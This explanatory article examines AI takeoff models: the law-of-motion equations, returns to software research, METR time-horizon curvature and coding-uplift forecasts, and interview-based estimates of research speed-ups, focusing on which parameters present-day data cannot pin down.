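# AI takeoff model parameters that present-day data cannot constrain

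## What takeoff models calculate and why some inputs lack data

An AI takeoff model is a set of equations used to estimate how fast AI would improve once AI systems do most or all of the research that makes AI better. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level at that research to far beyond it. Its length matters because *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) warns that institutions might lag behind a rapid acceleration and that there would be less time to put safeguards in place.

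For example, the model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper from the non-profit research group Forethought, gives a probability of about 60% that AI working on its own software would produce more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, in less than one year. It gives a probability of about 20% for more than ten years of progress in one year. According to the paper, readers should take the rough sizes of these results seriously, but not the exact numbers.

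The calculation is based on a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, and the research produces better AI. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, this loop does not necessarily lead to an "intelligence explosion", although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set one off. Ideas may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, or the research may run short of something that AI cannot supply. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats the outcome as depending on whether the feedback is strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. It tries to determine this by comparing the recent pace of software progress with the growth in the number of researchers behind it.

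Loops of this kind exist outside AI. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives the example of human population growth. The population took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people grew more food and found better ways to grow it, so each doubling took less time than the last even though it added twice as many people. In loops like this, returns eventually worsen and growth slows, so the accelerating period is the lower half of an S-shaped curve.

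In this literature, "software" means everything that improves AI other than more computing power ("compute"), including algorithms, training data and fine-tuning. In a software intelligence explosion, progress accelerates because AI improves its own software, without extra hardware. Many takeoff models isolate this case because new chips and factories take longer to produce than new code.

### The law of motion

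The standard equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity across an economy. Economists call it a law of motion because it gives the speed at which something changes. Forethought applies it to AI software. With the constants that only set units folded into one, it reads:

$$\dot{S} = a\,R^{\lambda}\,S^{1-\beta}, \qquad R = L^{\alpha}\,C^{1-\alpha}$$

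where:

- $S$ is the level of AI software, and $\dot{S}$ is the speed at which it improves.
- $R$ is the total research input. It combines $L$, the cognitive labour of researchers (human or AI), with $C$, the compute available for experiments.
- $a$ is a constant that matches the equation to the pace of progress at the start.
- $\lambda$ (lambda) measures how well research effort adds up when many researchers work at once. At $\lambda = 1$, twice the effort gives twice the progress. At 0.6, which is Forethought's choice, twice the effort gives only about 1.5 times the progress, because people duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.
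- $\beta$ (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. At $\beta = 0$ they never do, and constant effort produces a constant percentage gain each year. At 0.25, every doubling of software cuts the percentage gain from the same effort by about 16%.
- $\alpha$ (alpha) is the weight of labour against compute. At 0.5, doubling the labour and leaving compute alone raises $R$ by about 41%.

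Lambda matters because automation could supply millions of virtual researchers, and lambda determines how much adding researchers speeds up progress. Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, an overview of the research group's forecasting work, lists a July 2026 report arguing that limits on parallel work could delay a runaway acceleration even after AI has automated the research.

The formula for $R$ is a Cobb-Douglas production function, which multiplies the inputs together, each raised to a power, with the powers adding up to one. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes it as the simplest model of output that needs more than one input. Using this function means making the substantial assumption that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of compute, although the amount needed grows steeply.

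Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) build the opposite assumption into the same law in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their main equation leaves out labour, so experiment compute alone drives software progress. They say they chose this version mainly because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple. It also rules out a software intelligence explosion, because adding AI researchers cannot speed up progress. Much of a model's answer can therefore depend on the form of its equation, which is chosen before any parameter values.

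### When progress accelerates

Full automation changes one thing in the law of motion: the labour is now AI labour, and its quantity depends on how good the software is. If better software lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, then labour has doubled. Software can also make each AI researcher more capable, and Forethought converts such gains into the number of extra copies that would be equally useful. Labour is then proportional to $S$. Substituting this into the law, holding compute constant and dividing both sides by $S$ gives the percentage growth rate of software:

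$$\frac{\dot{S}}{S} = k\,S^{\lambda\alpha - \beta}$$

Here $k$ is a constant that absorbs everything else. The whole dispute over acceleration now sits in the exponent. The term $\lambda\alpha$ is the push from extra AI labour, after allowing for crowding and for the limited weight of labour in research. The term $\beta$ is the drag from ideas getting harder to find. Each time software doubles, the time needed for the next doubling changes by a factor of $2^{\beta - \lambda\alpha}$. Doublings come faster and faster if $\lambda\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, or, written as a ratio:

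$$r = \frac{\lambda\alpha}{\beta} > 1$$

The ratio $r$ is the returns to software research. It has a plain meaning: how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. "Cumulative" matters because today's software rests on all the work done so far. As Davidson and colleagues put it, 200 people working for a year supply twice the cumulative input of 100 people working for a year. (Some economists write $r = \lambda/\beta$, without the alpha. That version measures the returns to all research inputs growing together. The version with alpha applies when labour grows and compute stands still.)

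With Forethought's median values of $\lambda = 0.6$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, $r = \lambda\alpha/\beta = 1.2$, and each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. This acceleration is gentle. Software would have to improve about a millionfold, or twenty doublings, before its growth rate doubled. Raising $\beta$ by just 0.1, to 0.35, is enough to turn the acceleration into a slowdown, because $r$ falls to about 0.86 and each doubling then takes about 4% *longer* than the last.

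Cunningham and colleagues derive the same condition using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input, and for a simple power such as $S^{0.3}$ it equals the exponent. They ask how much the speed of improvement rises when the level of software rises by one per cent, with outside inputs such as human labour and training compute held constant. Software can affect that speed along several paths, so they multiply the elasticities along each path and add the products. The sum is the total feedback elasticity. Growth accelerates by itself if this total is above 1, stays exponential if it is exactly 1, and slows down if it is below 1.

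Existing software affects further improvement in two ways in the law of motion. It has a direct effect, with an elasticity of $1-\beta$, and it supplies AI labour, which adds $\lambda\alpha$. The total, $1 - \beta + \lambda\alpha$, exceeds 1 exactly when $\lambda\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, which is again the condition $r > 1$. The elasticity version has the advantage of not requiring the exponents to stay constant. If they change, acceleration at one moment does not guarantee acceleration at the next, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that a loop which helps only with some kinds of algorithm would produce a temporary "growth spurt".

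If the exponents stayed constant and $r$ stayed above 1, software in the equation would reach infinity in a finite time, because infinitely many shrinking doubling times can have a finite sum. No physical system does this, so Forethought adds a ceiling on software and lowers $r$ by a fixed amount with each doubling until $r$ reaches zero at the ceiling.

The full calculation is short enough to follow by hand. Forethought assumes software has recently doubled every three months and divides this time by the initial speed-up from automating research. A speed-up of 8 therefore gives a first doubling in about eleven days. The calculation then doubles the software, adjusts the next doubling time, lowers $r$ slightly and repeats. A user must supply four numbers: the initial speed-up, the starting value of $r$, the distance to the ceiling and the product $\lambda\alpha$, which sets how sharply the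 pace changes.

### Effective compute and the milestones

Takeoff models usually measure AI progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If a company trains an AI model with ten times the compute, using methods that need only a third as much compute for the same result, effective compute rises thirtyfold. Forethought estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold, or one order of magnitude (OOM), a year, and attributes half of recent progress to software and half to compute. It therefore counts six years' worth of software progress as three years' worth of overall AI progress.

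Effective compute has no definition until somebody chooses a measure of capability for judging when two systems have reached "the same result", as the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, noted in its 2026 model revision. The group now displays its forecasts on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks, and assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. It also concedes that a single figure for training compute is becoming an unreliable guide to what a system can do.

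Modellers place milestones along this scale. Forethought's is ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"), meaning AI that fully automates AI research. That definition is too loose to calculate with, since a company could in principle replace each researcher with one slightly better AI or with a million far better ones. Forethought therefore stipulates that ASARA replaces every human researcher at an AI company with 30 AI copies of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast, which raises research labour 900-fold. These figures are a convention, chosen mainly to fix one definition and keep to it.

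The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025 and revised in 2026, uses different milestones. The first major one is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the leading AI company's whole coding staff. Under the revised definition, the company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Next comes the Superhuman AI researcher, which can fully automate AI research and matches the best human researcher in research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. Further milestones lead up to artificial superintelligence, defined by how far it exceeds the best humans.

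The two models differ on what drives takeoff. ASARA adds a vast number of researchers of ordinary professional quality. In the AI Futures Model, research effort is the number of experiments a company can run multiplied by its taste in choosing them, and once coding is automated, the gains come increasingly from taste. Forethought judged ASARA weaker than the superhuman researcher in AI 2027, an earlier forecast from the AI Futures Project, and perhaps closer to that forecast's superhuman coder. Takeoff times from the two models are therefore not directly comparable, even when people agree on the parameters.

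### Which inputs data can settle

Some inputs to these models are recent trends that have been measured, though modellers can disagree about how long they will last. For each input, Cunningham and colleagues list the data that exist and the data they would like AI companies to publish. Training compute is among the better documented. It has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, although figures for models since 2024 are scarce. Total staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year.

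Software efficiency is harder to measure because researchers can't observe it directly and must infer it from the improvement that compute doesn't explain. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for training methods at small scale to tenfold for the entire process of building a model. But these gains are already happening, so better records would narrow the range.

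Some other numbers are missing only because companies keep them private, and disclosure could supply them immediately. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share of research spending that goes to running AI models as research assistants. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months, but the current share can't be calculated from that growth alone.

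The inputs that matter most in takeoff models are not identifiable in the statistical sense, which means that the available data could not determine their values even in principle. A longer series of the same data would not help. These inputs are unidentifiable for three separate reasons.

Some parameters lack data because the inputs have never been in the relevant range. Research staff and compute have grown together for years. A software intelligence explosion would multiply labour by hundreds while compute stood still, and there is no record of AI research under such conditions. Cunningham and colleagues give an example of two rules that can agree now but diverge under those conditions. Under the first, capability equals algorithm quality times training compute. Under the second, better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them, so capability equals compute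 times whichever is smaller, algorithm quality or compute. With compute at 100 and algorithm quality at 10, both rules give 1,000. If compute stays at 100 and AI researchers raise algorithm quality to 1,000, the first rule gives 100,000, while the second gives 10,000 and no further improvement in algorithms can raise it.

Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others showing that past algorithmic progress helped large training runs much more than small ones, which counts against the first rule. But they see two possible explanations. Good algorithms may need scale, or researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large scale because compute kept growing. In the second case, AI researchers facing a fixed supply of compute would look for other kinds of algorithms and might well find them. Both explanations fit the past pattern, but they have different implications for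 progress once compute stops growing. Experiments that limit researchers to small amounts of compute could provide some evidence, though they would still involve today's researchers rather than an AI workforce hundreds of times larger.

Superhuman AI researchers do not exist yet, so nobody can time one at work or count how many of its experiments succeed. Studies of present AI tools measure the uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up a kind of work) from current systems. Cunningham and colleagues think it is unclear what function combines human researchers, AI capabilities and experiment compute, because it depends on "the returns to intelligence", which they say are poorly understood. They add that measuring how strongly capability contributes to research at present does not require knowing the whole function. That is true, and the measurement is useful for the present, but it describes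 the function only at today's level of capability and leaves its shape at higher levels unknown.

Data cannot separate two parameters when different combinations of their values predict the same observations. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) works through the standard case of lambda, which measures how well extra research effort adds up, and beta, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If research input and output both grow exponentially, their growth rates determine only the ratio of lambda to beta. Doubling both parameters would therefore leave the observed growth unchanged.

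Real series are never perfectly exponential, but the closer they come, the harder it is to separate lambda from beta. Erdil and colleagues looked at productivity and research effort in the United States from 1948 to 2014. The two series have a correlation of 0.974, which reduces about 67 yearly observations to the equivalent of about three for separating the two parameters. Their fitted lambda was 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and they could not reject a lambda of zero, which would mean that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. Their estimate of the ratio of the two parameters was far more precise, provided one assumes in advance that lambda is positive.

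A takeoff model needs more than the ratio $r$, which determines whether progress accelerates but not how sharply. Suppose two modellers agree that $r$ is 2, but one sets $\lambda\alpha$ at 0.15 and the other at 0.6, the two ends of Forethought's range. Each adjusts $\beta$ to match, and steady past growth gives no reason to prefer either model. In the first, each doubling takes 95% as long as the one before, so without a ceiling the whole explosion would last about 20 times as long as its first doubling. In the second, each doubling takes 81% as long, and the explosion would last about five times as long as its first doubling.

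A takeoff model needs a value for every input, so modellers estimate the inputs that lack data in one of four ways. Extrapolation extends a measured trend beyond the range of the data, as when the AI Futures Project extends the growth of coding uplift until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Analogy uses a value from a better-documented field, as when Forethought starts its estimate of $r$ from efficiency gains in computer vision. Elicitation means asking experts, and one of Forethought's sources for the speed-up from ASARA is a survey of five AI researchers. Intuition is the modeller's own judgement after weighing the arguments, and many of the values in the AI Futures Model come from it.

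## Whether the time horizon trend curves upward

A takeoff model needs a starting point, the level of effective compute at which AI can take over research work. In the first version of its model, the AI Futures Project located the Automated Coder by guessing how long a time horizon it would need, then extending METR's time horizon trend to that length. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) puts the trend's long-run pace at one doubling every six to seven months.

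The result depends on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, which the model represents with a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor, $d$. Each doubling takes $d$ times as many OOMs of effective compute as the one before. When $d = 1$, growth is exponential and the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. The line curves upward when $d$ is below 1, which is called "superexponential" growth, and bends down when $d$ is above 1.

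Suppose effective compute grows steadily, so that OOMs translate directly into months. The first doubling takes 6 months and $d$ is 0.9, so each later doubling takes 10% less time. The time for $n$ doublings is then

$$T_n = 6\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-1}) = 60\,(1 - 0.9^{\,n}) \text{ months}$$

Suppose the time horizon first doubles in six months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times then add up to 60 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after five years. But the first four doublings take 20.6 months, compared with 24 months on a straight trend, where every doubling takes six months. At 20.6 months, the horizon on the curved trend is only about 1.5 times as long as on the straight one, while METR's error bars for a single AI have usually been a factor of about two in each direction. A trend through many AIs is more precise than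 any one point, but its curvature is much harder to estimate than its slope. The gap is obvious after four years, when a horizon that started at one hour would be about six weeks of human work on the straight trend and about 20 years on the curved one.

### The argument for an infinite horizon

The main argument for $d < 1$ is conceptual. An AI that beat human experts at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If AI reaches an infinite horizon with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially, because exponential growth stays finite at any finite amount of compute. METR considers this a good argument that the trend will eventually curve upward.

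A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that even a godlike AI is a finite system, so its horizon might reach 10,000 years but could not be infinite. But the forecasters define a task's length by how long it takes humans, so an AI has an infinite horizon if it can do everything humans can do, reliably and efficiently enough, even if some problems are still too hard for it.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gives a second argument in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025). He says that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, splitting up work and noticing mistakes. Those skills carry over from one long task to another, so he expects progress on long tasks to come more suddenly.

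The essay *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* objects that tasks can take a long time because they are hard or because they have many steps. More intelligence helps with difficulty, but if every step carries some chance of a mistake the AI can't recover from, it will always fail at a long enough task. For example, with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake per hour of work, the chance of success drops below 50% after 69 hours. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon to 138 hours, and only an error rate of zero makes it infinite. If such mistakes are what limits AI now, it is natural to expect ordinary exponential growth. METR's tasks mix difficulty with number of steps. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and an eight-hour one is to write custom code that makes a trading tool run 30 times as fast.

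Lifland considered this kind of randomness by imagining human coders sped up 100 times. They could make 100 attempts in the time allowed, so a 2% chance of success per attempt would give them about an 87% chance overall. This works only if they can tell which attempt succeeded, which is easier for code with tests than for a long project with a vague goal. Lifland thinks an infinite horizon is substantially more likely than a finite one.

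Even if the horizon becomes infinite, the argument doesn't determine when the curve begins or how sharp it is. Growth could stay close to exponential until AI had nearly reached that level. Lifland guesses, from his own coding experience, that substantial curvature begins with tasks that take weeks to months. He estimated how hard successive doublings would be without looking at what his estimates implied for $d$, and concluded that the model's formula curves too much at short horizons. He kept the formula because he found no better one that was equally simple. AI 2027 had used a $d$ of 0.9 for its superexponential case, and the new model's median is 0.92, partly because a value such as 0.7 fitted the past badly.

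### How far the forecast moves

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), researcher Thomas Kwa reports that this one factor could delay the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the factor's value. The factor also affects later milestones. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that, with the model's default settings, changing $d$ from 0.92 to 1 delays superintelligence from July 2034 to some time after 2045.

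Kwa also found that takeoff, measured from Automated Coder to superintelligence, lengthened from 2.7 years at $d = 0.90$ to more than four years at $d = 1$. The model's developers attributed this mainly to takeoff starting later, when the model assumes compute will be growing more slowly.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, made his own comparison in December 2025. His superexponential setting gave an Automated Coder in 2029, and changing only that setting to exponential gave 2034. When he also switched to the doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, the exponential setting gave 2030. The choice of years to extrapolate from therefore mattered almost as much as the choice of curve. Kokotajlo also doubted that everything else should stay unchanged, because someone who rejects the infinite horizon is interpreting horizons differently and may need a different threshold for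 the Automated Coder.

That threshold is a guess as well. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that Kokotajlo lowered his threshold from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At four months per doubling, this change brings the date forward by about six months. METR points out that nobody has defined what a three-year horizon would mean. It could describe an AI that does a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or one that does it alone. METR's suite has no tasks involving repeated exchanges with a human.

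### Different curves through the same points

Lifland was replying to titotal, a computational physicist who criticized the curves behind AI 2027 in June 2025. The forecast's superexponential case started from a 15-minute horizon and a first doubling of 4.5 months, with each later doubling 10% shorter. The horizon therefore became infinite after 45 months, and titotal pointed out that this would happen even from a starting horizon of one nanosecond. The forecasters answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable AI already is.

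In titotal's view, a more serious problem was that the data did not determine which curve was right. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to the 11 points then on METR's chart, and they fit almost equally well. The one with the shape used in AI 2027 reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend by giving reasons to ignore certain points. They put superhuman coders anywhere from less than a year to ten years away, except for one curve that levelled off and never got there.

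The forecasters agreed with this part of the critique. They also corrected several errors, and the fixes prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, accounted for most of a shift in Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. But they concluded that they should have given superexponential growth more than its original 45% probability, based on the conceptual arguments rather than the fit to the data. titotal's point about the data therefore stands, and the remaining dispute is over how much weight to give the conceptual arguments.

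More data did not settle whether the trend curves upward. Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to a later version of METR's results and found that they matched the past equally well. Moss then calculated when each would reach a time horizon of 125 years, a threshold some forecasters have used for the Automated Coder. The 95% interval ran from June 2031 to October 2033 for exponential growth, and from July 2028 to March 2032 for one of the accelerating curves. A curve with a ceiling almost never reached even one month. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. His estimate of that date hardly moved from his starting assumption, so the data barely constrained it.

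*AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data to estimate when growth starts to slow. Time horizons have kept rising since the paper appeared in February. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, and The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos, tested in March. The increase is evidence against an early ceiling, but it is also consistent with a later one.

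How METR measures time horizons may also affect the shape of the trend. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The time horizon of an AI improving at a constant rate would therefore grow quickly up to about 30 minutes and then more slowly. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same pattern as shorter ones.

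Most of the information about curvature would come from the longest tasks, where the measurements are weakest:

- Only five of the 228 tasks take humans 16 hours or more, which is still far short of the weeks to months where Lifland expects strong curvature. METR stopped updating the chart after adding Mythos in May 2026.
- Most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts behind them, only estimates. METR acknowledges that a systematic error in those estimates could make it misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.
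- METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. A correction like that changes the shape of the trend as well as its height.

Time horizons have doubled faster since 2024, but in December 2025 Kokotajlo leaned against treating this as evidence that the trend curves upward, because other benchmarks that nobody expects to curve upward had sped up too. He thought it more likely that the speedup came from AI companies starting to scale up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which they could not keep expanding at the same pace.

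### Coding uplift and revenue as alternatives

Kwa responded by building a model without time horizons. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and its median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032. It still requires a guess about how quickly automation increases as AI improves, and Kwa describes his inputs as educated guesses drawn from other models and from asking around.

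The AI Futures Project changed its own method in August 2026. It kept the time horizon as one option but gave the most weight to coding uplift (the speed-up for software engineers). An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simple version of the method assumes that the gain, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. It needs three numbers, and Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months for the gain, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19:

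$$\log_2 \frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 4.25 \text{ doublings}, \qquad 4.25 \times 5 \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is 1.04 now | 44 | April 2030 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
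| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 18 | February 2028 |

The last row shows that this method helps because so few doublings remain that curvature matters less. Getting from a 16-hour horizon to 125 years of human work takes about 14 doublings. If the first takes four months, all 14 take 56 months on a straight line. They take 31 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the one before. With uplift, the same curvature changes the answer by only three months.

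The largest uncertainty is now the present level of uplift, which researchers can at least measure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, while an internal Anthropic survey averaged 4. The doubling time is less well established. Anthropic's surveys imply about 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo lengthened this to 5, partly in deference to colleagues who felt progress was slower.

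The uplift at the Automated Coder remains a guess because no such AI exists yet. Kokotajlo set it below the 32 that the full model produces in its median case, because that model leaves out the possibility of using AI on coding tasks that humans do more efficiently. The full model also requires an assumption about how automation finishes. It uses an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks automated, with a ceiling above 100% so that AI eventually does all of them. Kwa calls the default ceiling of 105% somewhat arbitrary.

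The revenue method extrapolates the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters then guess what a company's revenue would be when it reaches the Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but the forecasters expected growth to slow, so they set the current rate at five- to sevenfold a year.

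Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from time horizon, uplift and revenue, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements, because the same person chose the uncertain inputs to all three. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

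## Asking researchers how much hypothetical AI help would speed them up

A takeoff model requires an estimate of how much faster software progress becomes once AI can do all the research at an AI company. Forethought puts this initial speed-up between 2 and 32 times the pace of 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. The first doubling of software takes about six weeks at 2x and under three days at 32x. If the other inputs stay the same, the whole intelligence explosion takes 16 times as long at 2x as at 32x.

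No company has a workforce like ASARA, which would provide 900 times the research labour of the company's human staff, so Forethought collected estimates from interviews, a poll, lists of possible gains, a thought experiment and a formula. Every estimate for ASARA itself was 10x or more. Forethought chose a lower median because weaker AI will probably have made the easiest improvements before ASARA arrives, but it did not calculate how much lower the median should be. Its distribution gives only about a 15% chance to a speed-up above 21x, although two of the estimates were 21x and 28x.

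### Five interviews

The 28x and the lowest figure for ASARA, 10x, come from the same five people. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews in March 2024 with current and former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewer asked them to imagine a company with ASARA's 30 copies per employee and 30-fold thinking speed. Compute for training and experiments would keep growing at its usual rate, and the company would have enough extra compute to run the copies.

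Each interview began with a project the researcher had worked on for at least a month. The interviewer asked how long it would have taken in this scenario, what would have held it up, and whether the copies could have improved the result. They then asked how quickly the company would make the progress that normally takes 3, 10 and 30 years. If a researcher brought up compute as a bottleneck, the interviewer also listed ways around it: running experiments without bugs, designing them better, making them smaller wherever possible, and allocating people and chips better.

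The table converts their answers into speed-ups. The last column multiplies together the gains that each person gave for the items on the list.

| Researcher | One past project | Overall AI progress | Listed gains multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x | 1.5x for 3 years' progress, 3x for 30 years' | 1.9x |
| 2 | 2x to 10x | 3.3x | No figure for some items |
| 3 | 8x to 11x, possibly far more | 20x | 400x to 20,000x |
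| 4 | 10x | 10x for 3 years' progress, about 3x for 10 years' | No figure for some items |
| 5 | No estimate | 3x for 3 years' progress, 5x to 10x for 10 years' | 1.4x to 1.5x |

Forethought summarises the overall answers as 2x to 20x, with a geometric mean (the usual average for ratios) of 5x. Without Researcher 3, the mean would be about 3.5x. Forethought then doubles the 5x to get 10x for software alone, because it attributes only half of AI progress to software.

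Compute keeps growing in the interview scenario, whereas Forethought's takeoff model holds it constant. Most interviewees named the running time of experiments as the main limit on progress, so they would presumably have given lower speed-up estimates if compute had stopped growing.

The answers also cover changes after the initial speed-up. Researcher 1 expected the gain to rise from 1.5x to 3x over a longer stretch of progress, and Researcher 4 expected it to fall from 10x to about 3x. Forethought's model already accounts for such changes through $r$, the returns to software research, so using a speed-up averaged over many years risks counting them twice.

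The researchers gave different numbers because they disagreed about how much better experiments could become. One researcher's "gut reaction" was that competent people already design them nearly as well as possible. Another thought that a few experiments account for most of the value, in which case a workforce that picked more of them could gain a lot. They also doubted that small experiments could replace large ones, because some methods only work at scale. One example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (training an AI on people's ratings of its answers), which may do nothing for a model as small as GPT-2.

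### Adding up separate gains

In *Takeoff Forecast*, the takeoff supplement to AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) report that the gains from the list multiply to a geometric mean of 14x, nearly three times the direct answer. Forethought doubled this figure too, to get the 28x. But going item by item did not raise everyone's estimate. Researcher 5's gains multiply to about half of their lowest direct answer, and the high average depends heavily on Researcher 3. Most of the figures also refer only to the experimental part of a project, so their product is not a speed-up for AI progress as a whole.

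Multiplying separate gains can make a forecast worse. If someone overestimates each of four factors by 50%, the product is about five times too high. Independent errors would partly cancel, but someone optimistic about one gain is likely to be optimistic about the next. The gains overlap too, since a better-designed experiment may also be smaller and have fewer bugs.

Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same technique for a superhuman coder, which implements experiments but mostly leaves the choice of experiments to humans. Eight researchers interviewed by Epoch AI had described forming hypotheses as fast and implementing them as slow, so faster coding could plausibly matter a great deal. The forecasters' guesses were:

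- **Flexible priorities, 1.5x to 3x.** A company could give all of its compute to the most important project, because the code for the next experiment would be ready as soon as the last one finished.
- **Smaller experiments, 1.2x to 2x.** Teams would look harder for cheap versions of each experiment.
- **Less waste, 1.2x to 2x.** AI would check experiments for bugs beforehand and stop them once the result was clear.
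- **More elaborate experiments, 1.1x to 1.5x.** One run could test several variables.
- **Lack of diversity, 0.8x to 1x.** Copies of one AI would share blind spots.

Together these come to 5.8x, which they lowered to 5x. Forethought cites this figure but regards the superhuman coder as somewhat weaker than ASARA. The figure is the only estimate below Forethought's median of 8x.

Extending the list to a superhuman AI researcher gave 417x, which Forethought also includes. Kokotajlo and Lifland had rejected that number because it "feels too high", and used 25x instead. They found the figure from the coder list believable, but had no measurement to check either list's result against.

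### Working with less compute

If everyone at a company thinks 30 times as fast and the chips stay the same, each hour of thought comes with one-thirtieth of the compute. Another way to estimate the speedup is therefore to ask today's researchers how much a cut in compute would slow them down.

Forethought attributes its 21x to interviews in which researchers expected 40% slower progress with a tenth of the compute. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's account, the source was an informal Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was indeed 60% of their current speed. The forecasters thought that work at leading AI companies depended more on compute, so they lowered the figure to 40% of current speed. They then extended it from a tenfold cut to a thirtyfold one:

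$$30 \times 0.4^{\log_{10} 30} \approx 30 \times 0.26 \approx 7.7$$

They wrote 0.22 instead of 0.26 and arrived at 7x, which covers only the faster thinking. They estimated "by brainstorming" that having 30 times as many researchers would multiply progress by another 3, with a range from 1.5 to 6. Forethought's 21x appears to be 7 times 3.

Using the poll's median unchanged would give about 14x for faster thinking and 42x overall. The forecasters halved the estimate for faster thinking, then tripled the result based on a guess about extra researchers. Both adjustments may be reasonable, but they reflect the forecasters' judgement rather than the poll responses.

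### The formula

Forethought also calculated a speed-up from its law of motion, using its median values for the weight of labour ($\alpha = 0.5$) and for crowding ($\lambda = 0.6$). It applied $\lambda$ to the extra copies but not to the extra speed, since a researcher who thinks faster gets in nobody's way:

$$30^{0.6 \times 0.5} \times 30^{0.5} \approx 2.8 \times 5.5 \approx 15$$

Treating speed separately accounts for about half of the 15x result. Forethought's simulation applies $\lambda$ to all labour, and by that rule 900 times the labour gives $900^{0.3}$, or about 7.7x. The result depends even more on $\alpha$, falling to 5x if $\alpha$ is 0.3 and rising to 45x if it is 0.7. The calculation shows what the assumptions imply, but it is not evidence for them.

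### The question in reverse

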